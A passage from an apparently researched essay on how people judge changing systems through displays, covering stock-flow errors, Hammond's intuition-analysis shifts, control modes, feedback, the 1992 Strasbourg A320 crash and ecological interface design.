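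Morrison and colleagues could not measure how much each part of the display contributed, so the side view and the arrow may account for little of the gains. They also tested an earlier version of the display than the one they describe, and they do not report how many harmless aircraft the teams attacked by mistake. The officers rated the evidence panel highly for avoiding such mistakes, but a faster defence does not stop a crew from mistaking an airliner for a threat.

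### A record that people had no time to read

Showing past changes on the screen helps only if people have attention to spare for them. Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues (2016), in *Supporting dynamic change detection*, tested a table that automatically recorded every change in the airspace around a simulated warship. Each entry gave the time, the aircraft and the change, and selecting an entry circled the aircraft on the radar. In earlier tests by other researchers, where people only had to spot changes, this table had worked better than four alternatives, including two kinds of instant replay.

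Vallières and colleagues gave 51 students more to do, asking them to classify aircraft by threat, decide how urgent each threat was, fire missiles and notice when a harmless aircraft turned hostile. Students with the table missed 14.9 per cent of the critical changes and those without it missed 13.2 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the students with the table let more hostile aircraft hit the ship and rated their mental load higher, at 7.2 against 6.3 on a ten-point scale.

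Students with the table spent only about 2 per cent of their time looking at it, so it is surprising that the table did so much harm. The researchers think it overloaded people's attention, because students who had it more often looked at a change without noticing it. This comparison is not entirely fair, because looking at the relevant entry in the table also counted as looking at the change, which gave these students a second way to look and miss. This problem does not affect the number of hits on the ship, which is the stronger evidence against the table.

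The table did help when a second group of 39 students had only to report critical changes. These students used it much more, for 11.5 per cent of the time.

The naval officers in the TADMUS test were also busy, yet they were attending to the prototype in two thirds of the observers' checks. The officers were experts and the students were not, but the two displays also differed. The students' table recorded past changes, but three quarters of them did not matter, and a student who wanted to know where an aircraft was heading had to find its entries and piece them together. An officer could see an aircraft's whole path as one shape on the side view.

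### When the level does not follow the flow

So far the line has shown the quantity that people wanted to know about. Trend lines cause a different kind of trouble when people have to work out one quantity from the trend in another. Suppose a tank in the chemical plant contains 1,000 litres of water and has a high-level mark at 1,100. Water drains out at a steady 50 litres a minute while the inflow rises and then falls:

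| Minute | Inflow (litres) | Outflow (litres) | In the tank at the end (litres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 1,010 |
| 2 | 80 | 50 | 1,040 |
| 3 | 100 | 50 | 1,090 |
| 4 | 80 | 50 | 1,120 |
| 5 | 60 | 50 | 1,130 |
| 6 | 40 | 50 | 1,120 |

The inflow peaks in minute 3, but the water keeps rising until the end of minute 5 because more is still coming in than going out. A supervisor watching a graph of the inflow sees the line turn down in minute 4 and may relax, but the water passes the mark in that same minute. If she does relax, she has recognised a pattern in the inflow, a peak followed by a decline, and wrongly applied it to the water level. To judge the level correctly, she needs a functional relation: each minute, the level changes by the difference between inflow and outflow.

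Educated people often misjudge how a quantity changes over time when they are shown its inflow and outflow. In an experiment by Linda Booth Sweeney and John Sterman, graduate students saw a picture of a bathtub with graphs of the water running in and out, and had to sketch how the amount in the tub changed. Fewer than half drew it correctly. In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2009) ran a series of experiments to find the cause. They found that trouble reading graphs, an unfamiliar setting and lack of motivation did not account for the errors, and that performance stayed poor across a wide range of display formats. They concluded that people make a fundamental error in reasoning about accumulation.

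*Stock-flow failure can be explained by task format* disputes this, arguing that the original experiments may have concealed what people understood because they relied on graphs with coordinate axes. Cronin and colleagues had tried other formats for this reason, so the objection must be that they did not try the right ones. The dispute matters to teachers, who need to know whether students lack the idea or fail to apply it. It matters less in a control room, because a graph of the flows is a poor way to find out how full the tank is, whichever explanation is right.

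*The more you see the less you “get”* reports an experiment in which 148 students of psychology, geography and business answered questions about inflow and outflow in an environmental system. The researchers first led them to think about either the whole system or its individual parts. Students who thought about the whole were better at inferring how the system behaved, and the benefit was larger with numerical data than with a graph.

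Taking a broad view helped people more with numbers than with graphs. This is consistent with Hammond's account, in which numbers encourage analysis, because people can think about the whole without judging by impression. Someone can keep the whole tank in mind and still add up the litres. The benefit may have been smaller with graphs because a graph already leads people to consider the overall course of events, which leaves less room for improvement. Another possibility is that the graph's shape is so striking that people copy it even when they are thinking about the whole. The result concerns only how much the broad view helped with each format, not whether people did better with numbers or graphs overall.

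### Choosing what to plot

A trend line makes it easy to see which way a value is moving, whether it has turned and whether its course looks familiar. The supervisor still has to work out how fast it is moving and how long she has to act, so she needs figures as well. If a tank might overflow, the display's designer should plot the level and the high-level mark on the same graph. A line for the inflow alone can lead her to think the danger is over as soon as the line turns down. If she has to control the flows, a graph of both inflow and outflow lets her see where the lines cross and the level stops rising.

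She also has to work out why a line looks as it does. A second line can help. When the temperature line is flat, for example, a line showing the cooling valve's position can help explain why. A correct altitude plot would have shown the captain of the *Vincennes* that the aircraft was climbing, but there was no second line to show what its pilot intended, so he would still have had to judge that himself.

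## Shifts between intuition and analysis as events unfold

A supervisor watching the same screen can start a shift reasoning step by step and be acting on impressions an hour later. Hammond explained such changes by inducement. He expected a supervisor's judgement to move towards intuition or analysis in proportion to changes in the task's features.

### From a surprise to a false cause

Hammond illustrated this with an imaginary operator. At first the operator reads the instruments one after another and has time to anticipate what each will show, which favours analysis. Then several instruments give unexpected readings at once, in no pattern the operator knows. With enough time, the operator can still work out the cause before acting. Otherwise the operator responds faster, with less awareness of the reasons, and may say afterwards, "I'm not sure why I did that!" Hammond stressed that unfamiliar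 readings are enough to cause this shift, even without panic.

Hammond expected that if the result of an operator's response is slow to appear, the operator will drift further towards intuition and eventually mistake coincidences for causes. He drew on Einhorn and Hogarth, who had built on the philosopher David Hume's idea that people connect events that occur close together in time and place. A supervisor who understands her plant and has only two or three explanations in mind can resist a misleading coincidence. Hammond thought that as her judgement becomes more intuitive, she considers a larger and changing set of explanations and her knowledge helps her less, so she relies on timing to identify the cause.

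Suppose extra cooling water in the chemical plant takes six minutes to affect the vessel's temperature. The supervisor opens the valve at 10:00, sees no change, and speeds up the stirrer at 10:05. At 10:06 the temperature begins to fall because of the extra water, but she thinks the stirrer caused it. The next time the vessel overheats, she may try the stirrer first and delay the cooling by several minutes.

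Researchers have tested only some of the steps in this account:

| Stage | What Hammond expected | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Expected readings, enough time | analysis | the highway study supports inducement, but its tasks did not change while the engineers judged |
| Surprise, enough time | analysis of the new readings | Mosier and colleagues' pilots checked more when their instruments disagreed |
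| Surprise, too little time | a shift towards intuition | hurried pilots searched less, though searching less is not the same as judging intuitively |
| Slow results | a further shift towards intuition | conjecture |
| Continued drift | coincidences taken for causes | conjecture |

The step about slow results does not follow from Hammond's own list of task features, because the list does not include feedback. A delay might make the situation less certain, which favours intuition, but it may also give the supervisor more time to think, which favours analysis. Hammond acknowledged that researchers had yet to find out whether people's judgement changes as a task changes. He also left out stress and emotion, which he called a serious omission.

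### Failure and the tendency to save effort

Hammond thought that in static tasks, people change their way of judging because it fails. Someone whose quick guesses turn out wrong starts to reason, and someone whose reasoning gets nowhere starts to guess. In a dynamic task, he argued, people can shift without failing first. For example, a supervisor who has made no mistakes may start judging by impression because two more vessels need her attention.

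Changes in the task and failure overlap as causes of shifts between intuition and analysis. A surprise is also a kind of failure, because it means the supervisor's forecast was wrong, and a failed action changes the readings she sees next. An experimenter could separate the two causes by giving one group less time while everything goes as expected, and telling another group that they are failing without changing their task.

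If failure leads people to analyse, those who keep failing at the same dynamic problem should become more systematic. Schoppek (2023), in *A dual processing approach to complex problem solving*, gave 73 students up to 15 attempts at such a problem. They used three sliders to give a simulated patient drugs A, B and C, and had to bring two invented blood substances, Muron and Fontin, to target levels and keep them there. The simulation updated every half second, and each attempt lasted about two minutes.

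Drug A raises Muron, which in turn raises Fontin. With Muron at its target, Fontin gains 50 units at every update. Drug C counteracts this through a third substance, but takes about 11 seconds to reach 90 per cent of its effect. A student who uses drug C to control Fontin is therefore always reacting to the effects of settings she has already changed. A better method is to leave drug C at 25, where it eventually cancels the 50 units exactly, and then raise Fontin to its target with drug B, which acts almost at once.

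Students kept drug C steady and adjusted drug B in only 8 per cent of attempts, and succeeded in 68 per cent of those. They varied both drugs in 78 per cent of attempts, and succeeded in 9 per cent of those. A second experiment with 77 students had similar results. Most students thus kept using a method that usually failed. This agrees with Hammond's view that failure does not cause shifts in dynamic tasks, but he did not explain why failure should matter less in such tasks.

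Schoppek's explanation is that people avoid effortful thinking when they can, which the psychologist Dietrich Dörner called a tendency to economise. Dörner noticed, for example, that people facing a complicated system often blame nearly everything on one central variable. If Schoppek is right, people favour intuition to begin with, and a display meant to encourage analysis has to overcome that preference. Schoppek suggests that people need a strong incentive, such as a reward or a threat to their self-esteem, before they think hard for long.

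Students who had already found the right settings could leave the sliders alone, so the success rates do not cleanly compare the methods. In the few attempts where students barely moved any slider, they always succeeded. The settings also do not show how a student arrived at them.

Schoppek tested more directly whether the students were analysing. Half of them also had to listen to sentences and say whether each made sense, which should have disrupted careful reasoning. They needed a median of 11.5 attempts, compared with 12 for the others. Perhaps most students were not reasoning carefully anyway, or the sentences were too easy to interfere. At least some students seem to have benefited from analysis when they could concentrate, because those who understood the system better needed fewer attempts when there were no sentences to judge (a correlation of −.51), while the correlation was close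 to zero in the other group.

### The four modes of control

The modes of control in Chauvin and colleagues' driving study come from Hollnagel's contextual control model, which gives time a central role. In the chemical plant, a supervisor in scrambled control would press one button after another. In opportunistic control she would deal with whichever light was flashing, and in tactical control she would work through the procedure for a weak pump and prepare for its next step. The model also has a fourth mode, strategic control, in which people look further ahead and consider higher-level goals, so she would also ask whether another vessel could take tonight's batch.

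In the model, how people respond depends on how much time they think they have. A supervisor who believes she has half an hour may begin a strategic plan that she cannot finish in the ten minutes she really has.

Feigh, Pritchett and colleagues (2005), in *Decision Making During an Airline Rescheduling Task*, tested this with 16 students who had to rearrange a small airline's flights after bad weather or a maintenance problem. The students had 3, 8, 13 or 18 minutes and afterwards reported which mode they had mostly used. With 13 or 18 minutes they reported looking further ahead than with 3, as the model predicts. Several of the poorer solutions came from students who reported tactical control with 3 minutes. The researchers suggest that these students were too optimistic about what they could do in the time. This explanation fits less well for other students, who reported tactical control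 and did poorly with 13 minutes.

In the last run, Feigh and colleagues announced two minutes into the task that an aircraft had to divert because of a bomb threat. Ten of the 16 students reported changing modes, but students in the experiment reported changes in both directions, and the researchers found no statistically reliable link between the surprise and mode changes. A surprise may lead some people to plan more and others to plan less, whereas in Hammond's account a hurried operator moves only towards intuition.

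### Looking for control modes in the brain

Self-reports depend on people knowing how they think, which is doubtful when they think intuitively. Rauffet, Said and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive Control Modes and Mental Workload*, therefore used a physical measure to compare the modes. They had 20 young men keep two simulated fuel tanks near 2,500 units by switching pumps on and off. Infrared sensors measured blood oxygen in the front of the brain, which rises when that area works harder. Each man did the task three times, twice with an additional job. Each time, a pump broke down for a long period after three fairly easy minutes.

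The researchers worked out each man's control mode from the levels in the two tanks. They classed his control as tactical if both levels stayed between 2,000 and 2,750 units, and as strategic if at least one went higher but stayed below 3,000, because he had kept a larger safety margin. If a level went outside the permitted range of 2,000 to 3,000, they classed his control as opportunistic or scrambled, depending on how far outside it went.

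The breakdown affected the modes very differently:

| Mode before the breakdown | Periods | Mode after it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 23 | 19 strategic, 1 opportunistic, 3 scrambled |
| Tactical | 26 | 9 strategic, 3 tactical, 9 opportunistic, 5 scrambled |
| Opportunistic | 3 | 3 scrambled |
| Scrambled | 4 | 4 scrambled |

Oxygenation was lowest in the tactical mode. Rauffet and colleagues concluded that tactical control is the most efficient mode because it kept the tanks within limits with the least mental effort. They suggested that a computer could one day detect when an operator leaves this mode and offer help.

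That would be premature, because tank levels are a poor guide to how someone is thinking. An operator who let a tank overfill because he was not watching it could be classed as strategic. A broken pump also makes it harder to keep both tanks within the narrow tactical range, however the operator is thinking. The brain measure has a related problem, because 26 of the 29 tactical periods came before the breakdown, when the task was easy. In the researchers' statistical models, control mode explained the low oxygenation better than task difficulty did, but three difficult tactical periods are too few to separate the two with confidence.

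### Planning without the resources for it

Kim, Stanslaski and Dorneich (2026) studied what happens when people's way of deciding does not suit the mental resources they have left, in *Adaptive Decision-Making Under Pressure*. Thirty-seven people played an air traffic control game in three sessions, at four levels of demand. They filled in questionnaires about their control mode and perceived mental capacity, and the game recorded their performance.

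People felt they had less capacity as demands rose and more as they gained experience. They planned further ahead when they felt they had capacity to spare, and this feeling statistically accounted for at least part of the effect of demand on control mode. Planning was associated with better performance when people felt they had plenty of capacity and the task was complex. People did worse when they planned despite feeling short of capacity.

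This match depends on the person as well as the task, unlike Hammond's match between mode and task. Two supervisors with the same screen and failing pump might do best with different approaches. An experienced supervisor could compare several ways of saving the batch, while a new one who tried this might lose track of the temperature and would do better to follow the emergency procedure.

The study followed the same people across sessions and levels, so differences between more and less able players cannot easily explain the results. But Kim and colleagues did not assign people to a control mode. Someone whose aircraft are getting too close together may feel short of mental capacity because the game is going badly, rather than the other way around. An experiment that told some players to plan and others to respond only to the nearest conflict would help settle which causes which.

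### Three minutes to think

Other researchers have tried to control how people think before they begin a task. Psychologists had reported that people sometimes choose better among many complicated options after being distracted than after thinking carefully. The options in such a choice stay fixed, so it was unclear whether distraction would also help with a task that changes over time.

*Non-Conscious vs. Deliberate Dynamic Decision-Making (2016)* reports an experiment based on the deer of the Kaibab Plateau in Arizona. There, the deer multiplied after people killed off most of their predators, then starved after eating too much of the vegetation. In the simulation, students decided how many deer to remove in each of 50 simulated years, and had to keep the herd as large and stable as possible. One group started at once, another first spent three minutes thinking about the task, and a third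 spent that time on Sudoku puzzles.

Among the 102 students with usable results, the three groups did about equally well. The herd collapsed for 37 per cent of those who started at once, 33 per cent of those who thought first and 23 per cent of those who did puzzles. With groups of 30 to 41 people, differences of that size could easily arise by chance, so the puzzle group's lower rate is weak evidence that distraction helped.

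Three minutes may have been too short to make a difference over 50 decisions. Once the simulation began, every student could think carefully or act on impulse, whatever they had done beforehand. The students also understood the system poorly. The land could support a steady herd of about 32,000, but their herds averaged 9,433 in a first run and 11,505 in a second. If hardly anyone knows how deer and vegetation affect each other, thinking about it for three minutes may make little difference.

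The score also measured only half of the students' goal. The researchers divided the average size of the herd by its standard deviation, so a herd of 3,000 that typically varied by 300 scored the same as one of 30,000 that varied by 3,000. A student who kept the herd small and steady could outscore one who came much closer to the goal.

*Conscious versus Unconscious Processing in Dynamic Decision Making Tasks* (2009) found that instructions to think consciously led to better results in the more complex of two dynamic tasks whose workings people could see. Research on distraction would suggest the opposite. The tasks' transparency may matter, because careful thought is more useful to someone who can see how a system works than to someone who has to guess.

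### Late results and unhelpful help

Delayed feedback also makes careful thought difficult. The psychologist Berndt Brehmer, whose work Hammond cited, and others found that people generally handle long delays poorly. If the supervisor in the chemical plant adjusts the cooling valve every two minutes and each adjustment takes six minutes to work, she is always waiting to see the effects of about three adjustments. When the temperature falls, she has to remember what she did six minutes ago and what the vessel was like then.

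These difficulties do not confirm Hammond's prediction that delay moves people towards intuition, because a supervisor who calculates carefully but assumes that the valve works within two minutes will also overcool the vessel. To test the prediction, researchers would have to measure both how people judge and how they perform, for instance by asking them to retrace their decisions after short and long delays.

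In *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments*, people who managed simulated software projects did best with cognitive feedback, which helps people understand how the task works and how they are making their decisions. They did less well with feedforward, which is guidance before they act, and poorly with only feedback on outcomes. Telling people more about their results does not necessarily help, because a manager who learns that a project is late still may not know whether she hired too few people or hired them too late.

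The kind of outcome feedback also matters. Neth, Khemlani and Gray (2008), in *Feedback design for the control of a dynamic multitasking system*, compared a running total of people's performance with feedback on only the latest state of the system. Both groups improved with practice, but those who saw only the latest state did better. A running total hides the effect of a recent action. If a supervisor has kept a vessel within limits for 90 of the first 100 minutes, the next ten minutes outside them lower her total only from 90 to about 82 per cent, while the latest reading shows the problem immediately. Neth and colleagues concluded that a lack of suitable information caused part of what had looked like a limit of people's mental resources.

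Lerch and Harter (2001), in *Cognitive Support for Real-Time Dynamic Decision Making*, distinguished monitoring, in which people keep track of the important variables, from control, in which they think of possible actions and choose one. In a real-time task, the situation keeps changing while people decide, so monitoring and control overlap and compete for the same attention. In two studies, they tried to free more of people's attention for monitoring and to support control with feedback, feedforward or both, but some kinds of support made performance worse.

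This may happen because displays compete for attention. A panel that forecasts the effect of every possible valve setting would help the plant's supervisor choose one, but she could not watch her other vessels while reading it. She might make a better decision about one vessel and miss a fault in another. The same could have happened to the students whose table of past changes drew their attention away from approaching aircraft. Software project managers can usually read advice between decisions, so advice that helps them may not help in a control room.

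### How practice turns analysis into intuition

A supervisor who has dealt with a weakening pump many times no longer has to subtract one temperature from the next, because she recognises the situation and remembers what worked. Herbert Simon, who studied expert problem solving, described such good intuition as "analyses frozen into habit". Practice can therefore move a supervisor towards intuition without any change in the display or the time available, and without making her less accurate.

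Gonzalez and Quesada (2003), in *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making*, describe one way this could happen. According to their theory, people store each experience as a situation, the decision they made and how well it worked. When they meet a similar situation, they recall the stored cases and reuse the decision that worked best, without needing to know why it did.

The researchers tested this with a simulated water purification plant, which they modelled on mail sorting at the United States Postal Service. The simulated plant had 22 tanks with two pumps each, but no more than five pumps could run at once, and the water had to leave the plant before set deadlines. Sixty-four students ran the plant 18 times over three days. Their performance improved, and their decisions became more similar from one run to the next. Students whose decisions were more similar across runs also performed better,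 and this similarity accounted for about 18 per cent of the differences in performance.

This fits learning by recognition, but other explanations are possible. Gonzalez and Quesada calculated similarity from the time of each decision and the amount of water in the tank. A student who controls the plant well will tend to have similar amounts of water in the tanks on every run, so good control could cause the similarity as well as result from it. The best performers also made very similar decisions from the start, before they had many cases to recall, so they may have worked out a good method early and kept to it.

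Schoppek predicts that once practice has made controlling a system automatic, people will find it hard to notice that the system has changed and to respond properly. Suppose a plant installs a new pump that vibrates strongly when it is working normally. An experienced supervisor may shut it down at once out of habit, while a beginner looks up what the vibration means. Hammond noted that when such a habit fails, the person may only be able to say that it has always worked "until today".

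### When experience is a poor teacher

Practice produces reliable intuition only if a person can learn from the results what caused them. In the stirrer example, the supervisor learns the wrong lesson because the valve's effect arrives just after she has adjusted the stirrer. If she always speeds up the stirrer five minutes after opening the valve, she can repeat this a hundred times and become more certain that the stirrer caused the effect. She would discover her mistake only if she sometimes left the stirrer alone.

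If a supervisor shuts a vessel down because she thinks its pump is about to fail, nobody finds out how long the pump would have lasted. She sees that no accident followed, but that would also be true if the pump had been healthy. Her early shutdowns will seem to succeed every time, so she cannot learn from experience whether she is too cautious.

Intuition is also less reliable for rare events, because supervisors have few chances to learn from them. Suppose a pump fails 70 per cent of the time after making a certain sound. A supervisor who has heard the sound 10 times has a 15 per cent chance of having seen the pump fail in half of those cases or fewer, and she could reasonably conclude that the sound means little. After 50 cases, that chance is well below 1 per cent. But she may never hear the sound 50 times, although she adjusts a valve thousands of times. Her intuition can therefore be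 excellent for the valve but poor for the pump, even if she feels equally sure of both.

The plant can provide some of the missing feedback. If the trend display marks the time of each adjustment, the supervisor can match a delayed temperature change to the action that caused it. If mechanics open every pump she shuts down early and tell her how worn it was, she can learn from the cases where nothing went wrong. A simulator can show her 50 failing pumps in a week, provided they fail the same way real ones do.

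## Simple pictures of complicated systems

Practice can teach a supervisor to recognise a failing pump if the same signs keep meaning the same thing, but on some displays the meaning changes. The digits 33 on an autopilot panel can stand for an angle or a speed, depending on the autopilot's mode, the setting that determines how it carries out a command. Kathleen Mosier, who led the study of pilots with conflicting instruments, argued in 2009 that modern cockpit displays encourage pilots to use intuition in a task that requires analysis.

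### Coherence and correspondence

Mosier's argument uses two standards of good judgement that Hammond had distinguished, correspondence and coherence. A judgement meets the first if it agrees with the facts, which researchers test by comparing it with the criterion. It meets the second if it is consistent with the person's other judgements and information. If the supervisor in the chemical plant says that the pump is certain to last until midnight, and also that it has a one in five chance of failing by eleven, her judgements are incoherent whether or not the pump fails.

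A coherent judgement can still be wrong. Thermometers in a vessel that were calibrated against the same faulty instrument may all read 71 °C when the water is at 78 °C. A supervisor who ignores them and guesses 78 °C is right only by luck.

Mosier also treats the two standards, correspondence and coherence, as strategies. A pilot who judges the distance to the runway by looking out of the window is pursuing correspondence directly. Another who checks that the speed, flaps and autopilot mode are consistent with one another is pursuing coherence, and relies on it to bring the aircraft to the right place.

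### Mosier's argument

Mosier starts from the physical world, where people have to weigh fallible cues. Early airmail pilots followed railway tracks, and some of their aircraft had a landing light slanted downwards to make the rails easier to see at night. A distinctive building marked a reporting point on a clear day but was no use in fog. With experience, pilots learned to combine such cues intuitively and could tell when it "looks right" to start descending.

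Her next premise is that instruments have replaced most of these cues with nearly exact readings. A pilot in cloud can read her altitude instead of averaging several impressions of it, but she needs to check that the readings, settings and modes agree with one another and with what the aircraft should be doing at that moment. If they do, she can usually trust them, so she achieves correspondence by checking for coherence.

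Mosier then argues that this check requires analysis. A pilot cannot average a mode with an altitude, and one wrong setting can lead to disaster even if every other setting is right. Brunswik described the same danger with his railway junction.

Mosier's last premise is that cockpit displays encourage intuition instead. Many are pictorial, such as the attitude indicator, which shows a pair of wings tilting instead of giving the angle in degrees. Many also leave out the data the computer used to work out its answer. Mosier cites the highway study and the experiment with icons and numbers as evidence that pictures induce intuition. She also borrows the researcher David Woods's description of such displays as "apparent simplicity, real complexity". In Hammond's terms, the displays' surface features favour intuition, although the task's depth features favour analysis.

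The premise about exact readings holds only while the equipment works. Mosier accepts this and cites a DC-10 that lost all its hydraulics in 1989, whose crew had to fly it largely by intuition. The premise that checking requires analysis is more doubtful, because people can see some inconsistencies without calculation. If a designer turns a row of dials so that every needle points left in normal operation, a pilot will notice one that points up before reading any numbers.

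Mosier had some evidence that pilots change strategy depending on the problem. In 2004, she and Jacobson studied pilots' incident reports and found that pilots tended to describe reacting to patterns of cues for traffic problems in good visibility. For equipment problems, they were more likely to describe checking one indicator against another until they had a diagnosis.

This fits Hammond's idea of inducement. But a pilot with another aircraft approaching may have less time than one with a faulty generator, so the difference could come from time pressure as well as the type of cue. The pilots wrote their reports afterwards, and someone explaining an equipment problem has good reason to describe a careful procedure. The reports do not show whether either strategy made the pilots more accurate.

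### The crash near Strasbourg

One of Mosier's examples is the crash of an Air Inter Airbus A320 on the evening of 20 January 1992. The aircraft was descending through cloud towards Strasbourg when it flew into a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board.

The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) describes a late change of plan. The captain had prepared for one approach but had to brief the co-pilot on another, which needed a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The A320's autopilot could follow a set descent angle in one mode or hold a set vertical speed in another. Pilots chose the mode with a button in the middle of the control panel and set the angle or speed with a knob further to the right.

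The same small window displayed the descent angle in one mode and the descent rate in the other. According to *Airbus A320-111*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, an angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and a rate of 3,300 feet a minute as "-33". Letters on the panel named the mode, but the digits were three times as large.

The two commands produce very different rates of descent. An aircraft flying at 140 knots covers about 14,180 feet a minute, so on a 3.3-degree path it loses 14,180 × tan 3.3°, or about 820 feet a minute. The Air Inter flight descended at 3,300 feet a minute, four times as fast.

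In *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993), the commission wrote that it could not establish why. It thought it quite probable that the pilots had confused the modes or set the wrong value, and very improbable that the panel had malfunctioned. In every scenario it considered, the pilots failed to notice the steep descent, although several displays gave them a chance to:

| Display | What it showed | Why the pilots could miss the problem |
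|---|---|---|
| Autopilot panel | probably "-33" | it looked much like "-3.3" |
| Vertical speed indicator | a needle at the end of its scale, and amber digits | the scale stopped at 2,000 feet a minute, and the pilots were new to the display |
| Flight director | centred crossed bars | centred bars normally mean that all is well |
| Altimeter | a rapidly falling height | they had to compare height with distance deliberately |
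| Navigation display | a detailed map | it showed nothing about the vertical path |

The vertical speed indicator was amber for about the last 40 seconds before the crash. With 28 seconds left, the captain noticed the aircraft was flying too fast and extended the airbrakes, but nothing suggests that he asked why it was speeding up. Ten seconds later, the aircraft passed a point where the pilots should have checked their height, and it was already about 550 feet below the minimum. The cockpit recording contains no sign of the check. The captain then remarked that they would have to watch that the aircraft did not descend, but the co-pilot was talking about their sideways position. Air Inter had not fitted its A320s with a system that warns when the ground is too close.

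If the pilots did confuse the modes, the crash supports much of Mosier's argument. The number and the mode were each valid, but the combination was wrong. The flight director is an even better example of a reassuring picture. Its bars were centred because the aircraft was following the autopilot's command, but they did not show whether the command made sense.

Other details fit less well, since the display that most likely misled the pilots was a number, and a picture of the vertical path might have helped them. In *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993), the commission asked for vertical speeds in unambiguous units and for a study of how to show the vertical profile. Later A320 panels showed the vertical speed in full, as "-3300".

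The crash also gives little evidence about intuition. Both pilots were concentrating on their sideways position and on preparing the aircraft for landing, and they left out many of the checks the airline required. They may have glanced at the vertical displays and had the impression that all was well, or they may hardly have looked. If they hardly looked, a display that encouraged analysis would have made no difference unless it had also attracted their attention. They also had little experience of the A320. The captain had flown it for 162 hours and the co-pilot for 61.

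The pilots had been taught to check each selection on the main flight display. The A320 showed the selected heading, altitude and airspeed there, but not the selected descent angle or vertical speed. Even a pilot determined to analyse the situation could not have checked the descent setting in the usual way, and would have had to look back at the panel where the mistake had probably begun.

### Skills, rules and knowledge

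The main reply to Mosier's argument comes from an approach that predates it. *Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) proposed that displays should show the relations that govern a system in a form people can take in by eye. Kim Vicente was an engineer in the United States, and Jens Rasmussen had studied nuclear plant safety at the Risø laboratory in Denmark.

Their proposal builds on Rasmussen's three levels of behaviour, which Cohen, Tolcott and McIntyre (1987) illustrate with fighter pilots in *Display Techniques for Pilot Interactions with Intelligent Avionics*. Skill-based behaviour is smooth and automatic, as when a pilot turns away from an approaching missile while adjusting to its distance and angle. Rule-based behaviour follows a stored rule, such as keeping to a certain height near a known missile site. In knowledge-based behaviour, people have no rule, so they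 reason from how things work. For example, a pilot whose sources disagree about a threat's location has to think about when each source tends to fail.

The levels only partly match Hammond's range from intuition to analysis. Skill-based behaviour is close to intuition and knowledge-based behaviour to analysis, and practice tends to move a task down towards the skill-based level. Someone following a rule can often report each step, as in analysis, without understanding why the rule works. The Strasbourg captain may have been following a rule when he used the airbrakes. Too much speed calls for airbrakes, and he could apply that rule without asking where the speed came from.

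Vicente and Rasmussen wanted displays that support all three levels and never force people to work at a higher level than the task requires. A supervisor should not have to reason from first principles to see that a tank is filling, but the display should help her if she has to work out why it is filling when it should be emptying.

They were most concerned about faults that nobody had foreseen. Operators handle familiar events from experience and rare but foreseen ones with procedures, but they have neither for unforeseen events. Rasmussen's group had reviewed 29 serious cases in the nuclear industry and 100 air accidents, and concluded that the human errors behind them occurred in situations designers had not anticipated. Designers usually listed possible faults and provided the information needed to diagnose each one, a method that leaves out any fault not on the list.

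Vicente and Rasmussen started instead from constraints, the relations among a system's variables that hold while the system works properly. The link between a tank's level and its flows is one example. A fault breaks at least one such relation. If the display shows that relation, operators can see the break even if nobody predicted the fault.

A designer finds the constraints by describing the system at five levels. For a plant that supplies hot water, the top level is its purpose, such as delivering 50 litres a minute at 40 °C. The levels below it are, in order, the balances of water and heat; functions such as storing and heating; the pumps, valves and heaters with their capacities; and the location and appearance of each part. A supervisor can move up the levels to see why a part matters and down to see how the plant achieves a goal.

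The resulting display may look simple, but it is not meant to hide complexity. Vicente and Rasmussen quote the control theory principle that complex systems need complex controllers. If a display leaves out some of the complexity, the designer, the machine or the operator still has to handle it.

### How a leak looks on the display

Vicente and Rasmussen's best-known example is a simulated plant with two tanks of heated water. Their paper *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II* starts from the problem that the properties that matter most in such a plant are invisible to the naked eye.

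Each tank's display shows the inflow as a horizontal bar, the outflow as another bar below it, and the water level between them. A line joins the ends of the two bars. It is vertical when the flows are equal, leans one way when the level should be rising, and leans the other way when the level should be falling.

Suppose 60 litres flow into the tank each minute and 50 flow out, so it should gain 10. If the tank also leaks 25 litres a minute, it loses 15. The supervisor sees a line leaning towards "rising" beside a level that is going down. With only a table of readings, she would have to subtract the outflow from the inflow, subtract the earlier volume from the present one, and notice that the results, +10 and −15, differ.

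The supervisor has found an inconsistency by comparing two shapes, much as Tang's participants could compare areas instead of multiplying. This challenges Mosier's premise that checking for coherence requires analysis. The designer did the analysis in advance by working out which relation to draw. The display should also make it harder to mistake a falling inflow for a falling level, because it shows both flows and the level together.

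She still has to find out where the missing 25 litres are going. The tank may be leaking, or somebody may have opened a drain that has no meter. With the picture, she can notice the fault without calculating anything, but she needs knowledge of the plant to diagnose it.

### What happened when people used such displays

*Integrated System Design* lists controlled experiments that favour ecological displays in fields including process control, neonatal intensive care, aviation and military command. Klaus Christoffersen, Christopher Hunter and Vicente ran one of the longest, in which six people operated a version of the two-tank plant for six months. Three used an ecological display and three used a conventional one. During normal operation the groups differed little on average, but people with the conventional display occasionally took about twice as long as usual. In groups this small, one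 erratic operator could account for much of that difference.

Anokhin and colleagues designed an ecological display for a nuclear power plant. According to *Exploring Effects of Information Filtering With a VR Interface for Multi-Robot Supervision*, the display reduced operators' errors, reaction times and workload.

These comparisons rarely isolate the effect of the display's shape. *Integrated System Design* credits the ecological approach with uncovering information that operators need and existing displays lack. The conventional display of the two tanks, for instance, left out the water and heat balances. Operators may therefore have benefited from extra information that would have helped them even as a column of figures.

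Some results are unfavourable. *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* describes a test by Jungk and colleagues of an ecological display for anaesthetists. Everyone using only the ordinary monitor recognised simulated blood loss, but three people who also had the new display did not. Eye tracking showed that participants with both displays used the new one as their main source of information almost half of the time, and eight of them never used the ordinary monitor.

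Those eight may have assumed that the new display contained everything they needed. The display may also have been poorly designed, since people paid little attention to some of its elements. In the next version, Jungk and colleagues removed those elements, moved the most useful information to more prominent positions and added more familiar gauges. The result shows that a designer can follow the ecological approach and still produce a display that makes people less accurate, though one poor display does not refute the approach.

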